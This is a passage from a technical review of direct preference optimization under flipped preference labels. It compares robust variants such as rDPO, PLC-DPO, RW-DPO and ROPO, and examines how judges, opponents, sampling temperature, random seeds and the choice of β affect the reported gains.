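PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO's corrections fell on them about twice as often as chance, but it still missed roughly 70 percent of the flips, whereas it found most of the flips in the simulations where they were clear-cut. RW-DPO also never fully reversed a label in the language-model test, because the chosen settings keep a pair's weight from falling below 0.54. At that weight, the strongest correction possible, RW-DPO almost ignores the pair.

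The comparison is unfair to PLC-DPO in one respect. Luo and colleagues used the weights that RW-DPO had applied during its second pass, but they recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model. By then, the policy had trained on every label twice. If it had memorized the wrong labels, their margins would look like those of correct labels, even if PLC-DPO had detected some of them earlier.

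Measurements during training support this explanation. In a run with 20 percent of labels randomly flipped, Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's average weight for the "flipped" state was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on unflipped pairs. About 38 percent of that weight therefore fell on flipped pairs, close to RW-DPO's 43 percent. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73 percent of the time.

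PLC-DPO was much worse at detecting flips when Cho and colleagues corrupted only what they call hard pairs. The same comparison was correct 49 percent of the time at 20 percent corruption, no better than guessing, and only 29 percent of the time at 5 percent corruption.

Even RW-DPO's better targeting catches few of the wrong labels. In 100 pairs with a flip rate of 30 percent, it flags about 9 of the 30 flipped pairs and 9 of the other 70. Discarding all 18 would leave 82 pairs, 21 of them flipped, for a flip rate of 26 percent. Plain DPO lost to clean-label DPO at 20 percent flips, so a drop from 30 to 26 percent can't by itself explain why RW-DPO beats clean-label DPO. The flagged flips may do more damage than the average flip because they contradict the policy most strongly. But much of the gain probably comes from how the method changes training on the other pairs.

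An experiment on PLC-DPO without injected flips suggests the same. When Cho and colleagues removed the "flipped" state, the method could no longer train on reversed labels, and its average win rate over DPO fell from 59.0 to 51.6 percent. Training on reversed labels therefore accounted for most of the gain over DPO.

Some of those reversals may have corrected natural noise. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the published labels, and PLC-DPO tended to give these pairs a higher "flipped" weight. But Skywork was also the judge, so this experiment can't show whether PLC-DPO gained by correcting errors in GPT-4's labels or by moving the policy toward Skywork's own preferences.

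### Which results agree?

The damage to plain DPO is more consistent when measured in odds than in win rates. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the win rate of Liang and colleagues' Mistral model falls from 90.6 to 82.7 percent, which cuts its odds of winning from 9.6:1 to 4.8:1. With 30 percent flipped, Luo and colleagues' win rate falls from 50.0 to 34.5 percent, which also cuts the odds roughly in half. The first fall is smaller in percentage points because the opponent, text-davinci-003, is weaker.

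ROPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO hold up well on UltraFeedback with flipped labels. A rival team found the same for ROPO and PLC-DPO. cDPO gives little or no protection in the two tests that include it.

RE-PO's rank changes the most. It beat DPO by 3 to 7 points in its developers' experiments but fell below clean-label DPO in Cho and colleagues' test with only 5 percent flips. The low β in that test may explain the drop, because RE-PO uses raw margins, which are proportional to β. For the same shift in log-probabilities, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 turns margins of 2 and −2 into 0.2 and −0.2. The formula for w then gives 0.92 and 0.88 instead of 0.99 and 0.55, so RE-PO treats labels almost alike whether the margin agrees with them or contradicts them. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO avoid this by dividing each margin by a measure of the margins' spread.

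rDPO's results are also hard to reconcile. At 40 percent flips, it beat DPO by only 0.6 and 1.9 points in Liang and colleagues' tests, compared with leads of 2 to 37 points on HH. Luo and colleagues found leads of 3.5 to 5.5 points over DPO, but in Cho and colleagues' tests on flipped Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k it was worse than DPO. The paper by Park and colleagues that Cho and colleagues cite for rDPO is about separating answer length from quality. If they used that paper's loss, their rDPO scores describe a length correction and don't count against the noise correction of the same name.

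## How far do the measures decide who wins?

Some of the disagreement between flip tests may come from scoring rather than training. Luo and colleagues scored the same models in two ways and got almost opposite rankings. These are their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-1.5B after two passes over UltraFeedback with 30 percent of the training labels flipped:

| Method | Preference accuracy | Win rate against clean-label DPO |
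|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66.9 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | 64.3 | 40.0 |
| RW-DPO | 61.2 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO | 61.0 | 54.0 |

### Wrong labels in the test set

Preference accuracy depends on held-out labels, and some of those are wrong too. Let η be the share of test labels that are wrong at random, and let a be the policy's true accuracy. The policy agrees with a label when both are right, which happens with probability (1 − η)a, or when both are wrong, which happens with probability η(1 − a). Adding the two gives

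observed accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)a

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong (η = 0.25), a perfect policy scores 75 percent and random guessing scores 50 percent. The 63.6 percent that Wu and colleagues measured for DPO on HH would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 77 percent. Measured differences would be half the true ones, so a two-point gap between methods would correspond to a true gap of four points, and DPO's 8.4-point drop at 40 percent flips to a true drop of about 17.

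Random test errors don't change the expected ranking, because a higher true accuracy always gives a higher observed one, but they make differences harder to detect. At η = 0.25 every gap in accuracy halves while the sampling error stays about the same, so an experimenter needs roughly four times as many test pairs.

Label errors that depend on the content of the answers are a bigger problem than random flips. If annotators favored long answers and a policy learned the same preference, the policy would agree with wrong labels more often than the formula assumes. It could then outscore a policy that matches the correct labels more often.

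Easier test pairs also raise the scores. Every method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is much more accurate on Golden HH than on UltraFeedback.

### Why accuracy need not predict the quality of text

Luo and colleagues' two rankings probably disagree because accuracy counts only the sign of the margin. Margins of 0.01 and 5 count the same, but they can lead to very different text. Accuracy also covers only answers the policy didn't write, while a win rate depends on the answers the policy makes most probable. Random test errors can't explain the disagreement, since they leave the order of accuracies intact.

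Flipped labels shrink margins without necessarily changing their sign, so a policy can keep its accuracy while staying too close to the SFT model. Luo and colleagues' results after one pass over the data fit this account. When 30 percent of the labels were flipped, DPO's win rate against the two-pass clean-label model fell from 37.8 to 26.4 percent, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 64.7 to 65.9 percent, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the harm.

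Earlier work had found only a limited link between such measures and win rate. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked Pythia-2.8B through DPO training, using an accuracy measure that compares the two answers' probabilities without the reference policy. Accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to their starting point, but the relationship did not hold in general. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows a similar mismatch for the DPO loss. In an example with known preferences, some policies have both a lower loss and a lower win rate than others.

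Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, report a strong correlation between accuracy on clean data and average reward. Their IMDb setup made such a correlation more likely. The held-out reviews resembled what the policies would write, because they came from the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large that the policies started from. One rule about sentiment also decided nearly every pair. UltraFeedback's answers come from many other models and differ in many ways.

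On general chat data, accuracy is therefore weak evidence about generated text. This limits what one can conclude from GAPO's HH flip test and PerpCorrect's Golden HH test, which both report accuracies.

### What the opponent changes

A win rate answers a different question for each opponent:

| Opponent | What a high win rate shows | Tests that use it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Preference training improved the starting model | Wang and colleagues; *When Human Preferences Flip* |
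| The dataset's chosen answers | The policy writes better answers than those it was trained to prefer | Wu and colleagues; Ray Chowdhury and colleagues |
| DPO trained on the same flips | The variant is the better choice for these labels | Cho and colleagues, on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k |
| Clean-label DPO | The variant makes up for the harm that flips do to DPO | Cho and colleagues, on UltraFeedback; Luo and colleagues |

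A rough conversion between opponents is possible if the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that A beats B then equal A's odds against a common opponent divided by B's odds against it. Applied to Luo and colleagues' win rates at 30 percent flips, this gives:

| Method | Against clean-label DPO (measured) | Against DPO trained on the same flips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 29.9 | 45 |
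| rDPO | 40.0 | 56 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0 | 69 |
| RW-DPO | 55.1 | 70 |

rDPO loses clearly in one column and wins in the other, although the model is the same. PLC-DPO's calculated 69 percent is also close to the 72.3 and 69.5 percent that Cho and colleagues measured at this flip rate on two other datasets. Against DPO trained on the same labels, its win rate would climb from about 54 percent without flips to 69, although its win rate against clean-label DPO hardly changed.

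The opponent's training time also matters. In a trial run with 20 percent flips, RW-DPO won 72.7 percent of comparisons with a DPO model trained for one pass. At the same flip rate, its win rate averaged 53.7 percent against clean-label DPO trained for two passes.

A weak opponent also shrinks the differences in win rate between methods, as text-davinci-003 did in Liang and colleagues' test. Win rates against the SFT model in Wang and colleagues' comparisons often exceed 80 percent, so a ten-point difference there can represent a larger improvement than a ten-point difference against DPO.

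The dataset's chosen answers are a fixed baseline, but how hard they are to beat depends on the age of the data. In the original DPO paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), DPO was the only method whose replies improved on HH's chosen answers, with GPT-4 as judge. HH is a weaker benchmark for newer models. When Cho and colleagues trained on it, every method eventually got worse, which they attribute to the training answers being worse than what the SFT model already wrote.

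### How much depends on the judge

Cho and colleagues checked some of the Skywork reward model's judgments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. They compared Qwen2.5-7B models trained on UltraFeedback without injected flips against a DPO model trained on the same data. Claude judged the answers to the 80 Vicuna prompts and to 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

| Method | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude |
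|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 76.9 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 71.9 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
| γ-PO | 51.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| rDPO | 55.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 51.0 |

PLC-DPO came first with both judges. On Vicuna, it led DPO by 27 points with one judge but only 11 with the other, although both judges saw the same answers to the same prompts. ROPO's lead over DPO was 22 points with the first judge and 5 with the second. On AlpacaEval 2, Claude put PLC-DPO ahead of ROPO by a quarter of a point, equivalent to changing one loss to a tie in 200 comparisons. When Claude instead graded each AlpacaEval 2 answer separately from 1 to 10, PLC-DPO averaged 5.80 and DPO 5.59.

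Known biases could account for some of this disagreement. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes how language-model judges tend to favor the answer they see first and the longer answer. Cho and colleagues randomized the order of the answers for Claude, and Skywork scores each answer separately, so position should matter little in their results. Length and style are harder to rule out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the measured style bias varied more than sevenfold before any correction, and warns that this bias could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown formatting.

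Judges can also favor text from their own model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to measure, because a judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better. UltraFeedback has a related problem, because GPT-4 provided the labels and has also judged some of the trained policies. The same problem arises when a gold reward model both labels and grades.

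AlpacaEval 2 offers a correction for length. It fits a statistical model of the judge's verdicts and uses it to predict the win rate if both answers were equally long. Cao and colleagues report win rates with and without this correction for Llama-3-8B, trained on UltraFeedback prompts without injected flips:

| Method | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 46.2 | 44.1 |
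| DPO with label smoothing | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| rDPO | 35.4 | 37.3 |

Correcting for answer length leaves the order of the methods unchanged but shrinks RE-PO's lead over rDPO from 10.8 points to 6.8, so more than a third of the original lead was associated with length. The Skywork win rates in the flip tests are not corrected for length, so they may also favor methods that lengthen answers.

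### How large a difference chance can produce

A win rate w measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √(w(1 − w)/n). Near 50 percent, this is 5.6 points for 80 prompts, 3.5 for 200, 1.8 for 805 and 1.1 for 2,000. Doubling the standard error gives a rough 95 percent margin, which is 11 points for the 80 Vicuna prompts and 2.2 for the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The difference between two methods' win rates has a larger error than either win rate alone, by a factor of up to 1.4 if their results vary independently. Using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces this error.

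Given these margins, some close results could be due to chance. With 30 percent flips, ROPO won 56.9 percent of Vicuna comparisons against clean-label DPO, which is 1.2 standard errors above 50. PLC-DPO's 61.9 percent is about 2.1 standard errors above 50, and its lead over ROPO is four prompts. In Liang and colleagues' test of Mistral with 40 percent flips, rDPO's lead of about half a point over DPO could also easily be due to chance, because AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give each score a standard error of 1.3 points. ROPO's lead of 5 points over DPO in the same test is almost three times the standard error of the difference.

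The choice of prompt set can matter more than its size. Without flipped labels, PLC-DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B had a win rate against DPO of 66.9 percent on Vicuna, 52.5 percent on UltraFeedback and 42.5 percent on MT-Bench. PLC-DPO scored higher on Vicuna than on any of the other six sets, and Vicuna is also the set for which Cho and colleagues tabulate their UltraFeedback flip test results.

All these standard errors cover only the choice of prompts. Training the same method again with a different random seed produces a different model, because the seed can change the initial values of added parameters and the order of the data. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds on UltraFeedback and compared all three models with the first one. The three models averaged 46.9 percent on the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and 41.3 percent on Vicuna. The first model ties with itself and so scores 50 percent,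 so the other two averaged about 45 percent on UltraFeedback and 37 percent on Vicuna. On 2,000 prompts, 45 percent is four standard errors below 50, even though the models differed only in their seeds.

The first DPO model was apparently strong, so a variant would look worse against it than against a typical DPO run, and better against a weak one. PLC-DPO had a small lead on UltraFeedback in the single-run results, but in the three-seed comparison it scored 54.8 percent and ROPO scored 55.8, so the lead was not stable.

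*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the same problem in another kind of fine-tuning. With the data, recipe and benchmark fixed, the variation between training seeds was about twice the usual sampling error. On a 2,000-prompt test, that ratio would raise a single run's total uncertainty from 1.1 points to about 2.5.

Averaging over seeds helps, but three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation. With three seeds, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. RW-DPO at 30 percent flips averaged 55.1 percent with a standard deviation of 2.9, so its interval runs from 48 to 62 percent. The result at that one flip rate doesn't establish that RW-DPO beats clean-label DPO. The evidence is stronger at 10 percent flips, where the average was 53.4 percent and the standard deviation was 1.2.

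The random choice of which labels to flip is another source of variation. In a large dataset, it hardly affects the number of flips. With 19,852 pairs and a flip rate of 20 percent, the share of flipped labels typically varies by 0.3 percentage points. But one draw may flip more of the influential pairs than another. Giving every method the same corrupted dataset makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure how much the result depends on the draw.

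| Study | Variation the study reports | Training seeds | Flip draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, IMDb | Between generated reviews | No spread reported | No spread reported |
| Wu and colleagues, HH | None | No spread reported | No spread reported |
| Cho, Kim and Kim | Between training runs | Three, without flips | No spread reported |
| Cho and colleagues | Between training runs | Three, without flips | One per flip rate, shared by all methods |
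| Luo and colleagues | Between seeds | Three at every flip rate | Not separated from seeds |

Cho, Kim and Kim reported results for their development seed separately, since the choices they made while developing GAPO might have suited that seed. On three other seeds, GAPO's ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate averaged 38.2 percent and SimPO's 33.8, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.4. The gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, but the runs contained no injected flips.

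Separating the effect of the training seed from the effect of which labels were flipped would take two sets of runs. An experimenter would train with several seeds on one corrupted dataset, then with one seed on several corrupted datasets.

### Sampling temperature

A model's score also depends on how it turns probabilities into text. At sampling temperature T, the chance of choosing each token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At T = 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token.

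Suppose every step offers one good token and one bad one. Policy A always gives the good token a probability of 0.55. Policy B gives it 0.9 at four steps out of five and 0.1 at the fifth. With greedy decoding, A picks the good token every time and B picks it 80 percent of the time. Sampling at T = 1 reverses the ranking, because A then picks the good token 55 percent of the time and B picks it 74 percent of the time.

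Greedy decoding can therefore hide small margins, one of the main effects of random flips. A method that enlarges margins, such as rDPO, may have a larger advantage over DPO at a higher temperature.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues measured mean reward on IMDb at several temperatures after training with a 40 percent flip rate. Across these temperatures, rDPO had the highest reward among the DPO-type methods and rPPO had the highest among the PPO variants, so their result doesn't depend on one choice of temperature.

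Wu and colleagues varied the temperature on TL;DR, with these win rates:

| Temperature | DPO | Dr. DPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1 | 62.4 | 17.3 |
| 0.25 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 71.3 | 24.6 |
| 0.75 | 39.5 | 63.9 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 6.5 |

Dr. DPO wins at every temperature, but its lead ranges from 6.5 to 24.6 points. Testing only at T = 1 would show about a quarter of the lead found at T = 0.5.

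On HH, changing the evaluation setting reversed a ranking. Without injected flips, DPO led IPO by 3.6 points in Wu and colleagues' main comparison but trailed it by 2.9 in their second round, which used a temperature of 0.7. They describe this as the temperature for the GPT-4 evaluation, so it may have applied to the judge rather than to the policies.

Cho et al. and Luo et al. both used greedy decoding in their flip tests. Their rankings of PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and rDPO may not hold for a chatbot that samples at a higher temperature.

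## Do the gains survive a well-tuned β?

Random flips shrink the margins, which greedy decoding can hide. In theory, training plain DPO with (1 − 2ε)β instead of β would also undo much of the shrinkage. A fair baseline for a robust loss is therefore DPO with β tuned for the noisy labels.

None of the main flip tests compares the robust methods with DPO at a well-tuned β. The experimenters kept DPO's β fixed as the flip rate rose, so part of each robust method's lead may come from a poorly tuned baseline. Smaller experiments suggest that tuning β would close some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

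### How the main tests set β

| Test | β for plain DPO | Learning rate | What the experimenters adjusted for the robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO on HH | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Nothing; β′ stayed at its default of 1 |
| UDPO on HH and TL;DR | 0.1 on HH, 0.5 on TL;DR | 5 × 10⁻⁶ on HH | Three noise settings per method at each flip rate |
| ROPO | Chosen without injected flips | Chosen without injected flips | ε for rDPO and cDPO at each flip rate |
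| PLC-DPO | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | Nothing; one fixed recipe |
| RW-DPO on UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | True ε for rDPO and cDPO; RW-DPO's cut-off, in one run at 20 percent flips |

Plain DPO's β and learning rate were not retuned at any flip rate in these tests. The β values of 0.1 and 0.5 follow the original DPO recipe for the two datasets.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning β by hand can improve DPO, but consider it too time-consuming for regular use. In their own results on the published HH labels, raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 lifted DPO's win rate from 54.4 to 55.4 percent. That cut Dr. DPO's lead from 2.3 points to 1.3, although a change this small could be chance.

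The effect was larger when they replaced DPO's measure of distance from the reference policy with an α-divergence (α = 0.7). This variant won 41.2 percent of comparisons at β = 0.1 and 58.5 percent at β = 10⁻⁶, more than Dr. DPO's 56.7 percent. The two distance measures put β on different scales, so DPO would not need such an extreme value. But testing the variant only at the default β would have placed it 13 points below DPO instead of 4 points above.

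Choosing β well is harder than choosing most other settings. With unlimited data, β changes how far the policy moves but not the margins DPO reaches. Log-loss and preference accuracy on held-out pairs depend only on those margins, so they are little help in judging whether the policy has moved far enough. To find that out, an experimenter has to generate answers with each candidate model and have a judge score them, which takes much more work.

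### Experiments that changed β

In the experiments where they measured DPO's decline on TL;DR and HH, Gao and colleagues also raised β from 0.5 to see whether keeping the model closer to the reference policy would protect against wrong labels. It generally didn't, and on TL;DR with random flips it sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did significant harm.

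The result on β fits the theory. If flips already hold the policy too close to the reference policy, a larger β makes the problem worse. But the theory's main prediction is that a smaller β helps, and an experiment that raises β can't test that.

Wu and colleagues lowered β on IMDb with 40 percent of the labels flipped, but the policy still earned less reward than one trained without flips. They conclude that tuning β does not solve the problem of flipped labels, although it had helped with a poor reference policy.

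They plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy, which can distinguish two kinds of damage. If flipped labels only make the policy move less far from the reference, it stays on the same curve as policies trained on clean labels, and a lower β moves it further along. If the policy falls below that curve, it gets less reward at the same KL divergence because it has moved partly in the wrong direction, which no value of β can correct.

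Both kinds of damage seem to occur on IMDb. At β = 0.1, flipping 10 or 30 percent of the labels slowed the policy's movement away from the reference policy, as the shrinkage argument predicts. At 40 percent flips, a lower β did not restore the performance of clean-label DPO, which suggests some error in direction as well. The lower β may still have helped, because some loss was unavoidable at this flip rate, where the labels carry only about 4 percent of their original information.

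In a third experiment, a much larger β was better. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums it already solved reliably, keeping only those where all eight sampled answers were correct. The model then compared its own answers in pairs. For each sum, the answer with the most wins became the chosen answer for DPO, and the one with the fewest became the rejected answer.

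The test consisted of 200 harder sums with eight attempts at each. The measure pass@1 is the average share of correct attempts, and pass@8 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Hiss and colleagues changed β while keeping the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and training for four passes:

| β | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 31.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
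| 2 | 12.8 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 53.0 |
| Base model, no DPO | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| SFT instead of DPO | 14.6 | 51.0 |

With the common default of β = 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. With β = 5 it improved on the base model, but ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers did at least as well on pass@1. Hiss and colleagues suspect that the labels the model made itself were very noisy. On these easier problems, the model's rankings of its own answers correlated on average only 0.15 with a much larger model's rankings.

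This experiment shows how much harm DPO can do at a default β when its labels contain little useful information. It is not a label-flip test, because the labels' error rate is unknown. Both answers in every pair were also correct, so the model would have learned little about getting sums right even from a perfect judge's labels.

Hiss and colleagues also trained on pairs with completely random labels, using GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They searched over β, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, and kept the best configuration for each method. DPO on random labels scored 67.7 percent, close to the base model's 67.8. In Gao and colleagues' test, however, random labels at β = 0.5 made the policy worse than the SFT model. The tasks differ, but tuning may prevent much of the damage from random labels.

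### Why the best β can rise or fall

The prediction of a smaller β assumes unlimited data. But with limited data, the policy also learns random errors, which favors a larger β because it limits how much those errors change the policy.

A simplified calculation shows how they combine. Suppose the learned margin of a pair is (1 − 2ε)d plus a random error, where d is the true margin. Let r be the typical size of the random error divided by the typical size of d, and let β₀ be the right value for unlimited clean labels. The β that brings the policy closest to the ideal shift, measured by mean squared error, is

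β = β₀ × [ (1 − 2ε) + r² / (1 − 2ε) ]

The first term undoes the shrinkage. The second keeps the policy from moving too far on random errors, and flips make it larger. The best β as a multiple of β₀ is:

| Random error relative to true margin (r) | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.27 | 5.20 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, the best β is about a quarter of the original β₀ when random errors are small, and more than five times β₀ when the errors are as large as the true margins. Between these extremes, the best β may hardly change. This calculation assumes that training errors are independent of the data, which real ones are not, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

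The self-judged sums are close to the bottom row or beyond it, because their true margins were small and the model saw each pair four times. The IMDb test is closer to the top row, with a clear preference and a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' default of 0.5 was already five times the value others use on HH, which may be why increasing it further didn't help.

The best β also depends on the quality of the reference policy. When Wu and colleagues put low-quality answers into the fine-tuning data, the best β fell as the share of those answers rose, on both IMDb and HH. When all the IMDb fine-tuning data was low-quality, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. Moving away from the reference helps more when the reference is poor.

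In some runs, β may barely matter. At β = 0.01, a shift of 20 in log-probability produces a margin of only 0.2, and the slope of the DPO loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45. While margins are this small, β mostly multiplies the whole gradient by a constant. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel that constant because they divide each update by the gradient's typical size. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how far the policy moves. For tests at β = 0.01, such as those of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, tuning the learning rate could therefore help plain DPO more than tuning β.

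### An error of scale in RW-DPO's simulations

Luo and colleagues come closest to comparing tuned methods in their simulations. They set aside a random fifth of the comparisons with correct labels as validation data, then chose the settings for each robust method that gave the lowest log-loss on those labels. For rDPO and cDPO, this meant choosing the assumed flip rate. An experimenter with noisy preference data would rarely have such a clean validation set.

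Under random flips, rDPO had a lower relative error than DPO (0.406 against 0.632) only because its estimate had a better length, since both methods missed the true direction by 0.383 radians. Plain DPO was at a disadvantage because it had no setting to tune in this comparison. If an estimated vector misses the true direction by an angle θ, choosing the best length for it leaves a relative error of sin θ. For θ = 0.383 that is 0.374, which is lower than rDPO's 0.406 and slightly lower than the 0.381 of RW-DPO, the most accurate method. A validation set would not identify the best length perfectly, but with hundreds of clean comparisons and only one number to choose, it should come close. Tuning one constant would therefore have given plain DPO nearly all of the robust methods' advantage.

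The simulations also include errors that rescaling can't fix. In another set of runs, the chance of a flip depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips pulled DPO's estimate away from the true direction, by an average of 0.591 radians. RW-DPO reduced the average error to 0.566 radians, the lowest of any method but only about 4 percent below DPO's. At a flip rate of 40 percent, every method missed the true direction by more than 1 radian, or 57 degrees.

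The simulations show that a robust loss can look much better than DPO without ranking answers any better. Language models differ from the simulated models, though, because they aren't weighted sums of fixed features and β affects their training in more ways than scaling a finished estimate.

### Results above clean-label DPO

A method that only undoes the effect of injected flips can at best match clean-label DPO. Several methods have beaten clean-label DPO or improved as the flip rate rose. Random flips can only remove information, so these results suggest that the run without flips had room for improvement.

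Luo and colleagues used a very weak penalty to pull all parameters toward zero in their simulations. They explain that a penalty as strong as the one that keeps a language model close to its reference policy would make every estimate too small, including the estimate from correct labels. A method that inflates its estimates could then appear to beat a fit to perfect data. With the weak penalty and no flipped labels, no method beat DPO, which had a relative error of 0.162, compared with 0.178 for RW-DPO and 0.250 for PLC-DPO.

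In their language-model test, by contrast, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat clean-label DPO by 3 to 5 points at every flip rate. Inflated margins are a plausible reason, because Luo and colleagues note that reducing the weight of suspect pairs makes the margins larger each time the model is refitted.

The results without flipped labels support this explanation. After one pass through the data, PLC-DPO won 48.5 percent of comparisons with the model trained for two passes on clean labels, RW-DPO won 48.8 percent and DPO won 37.8 percent. After two passes, the robust losses' leads over DPO shrank from about 11 points to about 3. Plain DPO seems to have been learning much the same thing more slowly, and a higher learning rate might have had a similar effect to the robust losses.

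Preference accuracy provides no evidence that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO learned a better ranking than DPO. Even without flips, it was lower for RW-DPO (65.1 percent) and PLC-DPO (64.0) than for DPO (66.7). In a trial run with 20 percent flips, RW-DPO's win rates at cut-offs of 0.85, 1 and 1.25 were within 0.1 points of each other, even though a higher cut-off flags fewer pairs.

Natural noise is another possible explanation. A method that corrected some of GPT-4's errors in UltraFeedback could legitimately beat DPO when trained on the published labels. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs could still fall, because their labels contain the same kinds of errors. Relabeling those pairs with the reward model that judged the answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also had lower accuracy on the new labels, inflated margins would be the more likely cause.

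On HH, the policy may have moved too far instead of too little. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7 percent without flips to 61.7 percent with 40 percent flips. Because opposing labels cancel, flipping 40 percent of them removes about 80 percent of the net push toward the better answers, which would restrain the policy in roughly the way a larger β does. If that restraint improved the answers, then β = 0.1 was too small for Dr. DPO on the published labels. DPO's small gain at β = 0.15 also suggests that 0.1 was too small. Chance may have contributed to Dr. DPO's rise, which was only 3.1 points when Wu and colleagues repeated the judging.

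Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with rDPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 1,697 preference pairs about financial decisions, written by GPT-4o, in which the chosen answer was always the less risky one. They then deliberately flipped about 27 percent of the labels and trained with rDPO. They report that this worked better than DPO but give no figures. They liken the effect to label smoothing and suspect that the noise reduced overoptimization.

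This result is especially informative because rDPO's loss is unbiased. Flipping labels and correcting for the flips adds randomness but no information. If the policy really improved, the cause must have been regularization or a change in the size of the updates. The experimenter could have tried to get the same effect by tuning β, the learning rate or the length of training, without flipping any labels.

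The same experiments included higher flip rates, with five seeds each. At 38 percent flips, rDPO won 65.8 percent of comparisons with the SFT model and DPO won 60.4 percent. At 47.5 percent flips, the win rates were 59.0 and 55.4 percent. rDPO used the same training settings as DPO, and its win rates had standard deviations of about 5 points. These leads are therefore weak evidence that rDPO would beat DPO with its own best settings.

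### What rescaling can't explain

PLC-DPO provides the best argument against a pure scale effect. Cho and colleagues tested a version that only rescales the training signal, without training on reversed labels. It won 51.2 percent of comparisons with DPO, while the full method won 59.0. Rescaling accounted for little more than 1 of the 9 points that PLC-DPO gained. Testing one rescaled version is weaker evidence than a search over β and the learning rate, and these runs had no injected flips, but the difference is large enough to show that the shape of the loss matters.

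A comparison with cDPO supports this. In Luo and colleagues' test with 10 percent flips, PLC-DPO placed about 11 percent of its weight on reversed labels and cDPO placed 10 percent. Against clean-label DPO, PLC-DPO won 53.7 percent of comparisons and cDPO won 43.9 percent. cDPO gives every pair the same correction, while PLC-DPO's correction depends on the margin. That dependence can help even if the method doesn't find the flipped pairs, for example by changing how strongly the policy learns from pairs it already ranks clearly.

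Dr. DPO's lead on HH doesn't come from moving further from the reference policy, either. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, its win rate was almost 13 points higher than DPO's, although its KL divergence from the reference policy was slightly lower, at 7.96 compared with 8.32. If DPO's only problem had been staying too close to the reference policy, Dr. DPO should have had to move further to do better.

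Dr. DPO also does better in Wu and colleagues' tests at other values of β. It has higher accuracy at every β tested on HH, and they report higher rewards for it across different values on IMDb, both without flips and with 40 percent flips. A method that leads at every β tested also leads when each method uses its own best value from that range. These results don't include win rates on HH, and the learning rate was not varied, but among the language-model tests they come closest to a comparison with a tuned DPO.

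Even rDPO can do more in a language model than correct the scale of the margins, which is all it did in the simulations. With 40 percent of the labels flipped on Golden HH, its preference accuracy was 37 points higher than DPO's. Rescaling the margins can't explain that gap, because it doesn't change preference accuracy.

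## Do the gains survive early stopping?

Memorized wrong labels could explain plain DPO's collapse on Golden HH, which rescaling can't. Early stopping is the simplest defense against memorization. If the robust losses help mainly by preventing it, stopping at the right time should give plain DPO much of the same benefit.

None of the main flip tests compares every method at its own best checkpoint, so nobody has directly tested whether the gains survive early stopping. The few published scores from partway through training are mixed. Stopping early would have narrowed the gap on IMDb, but stopping after one pass on UltraFeedback would have made every method worse.

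### Why networks fit wrong labels late

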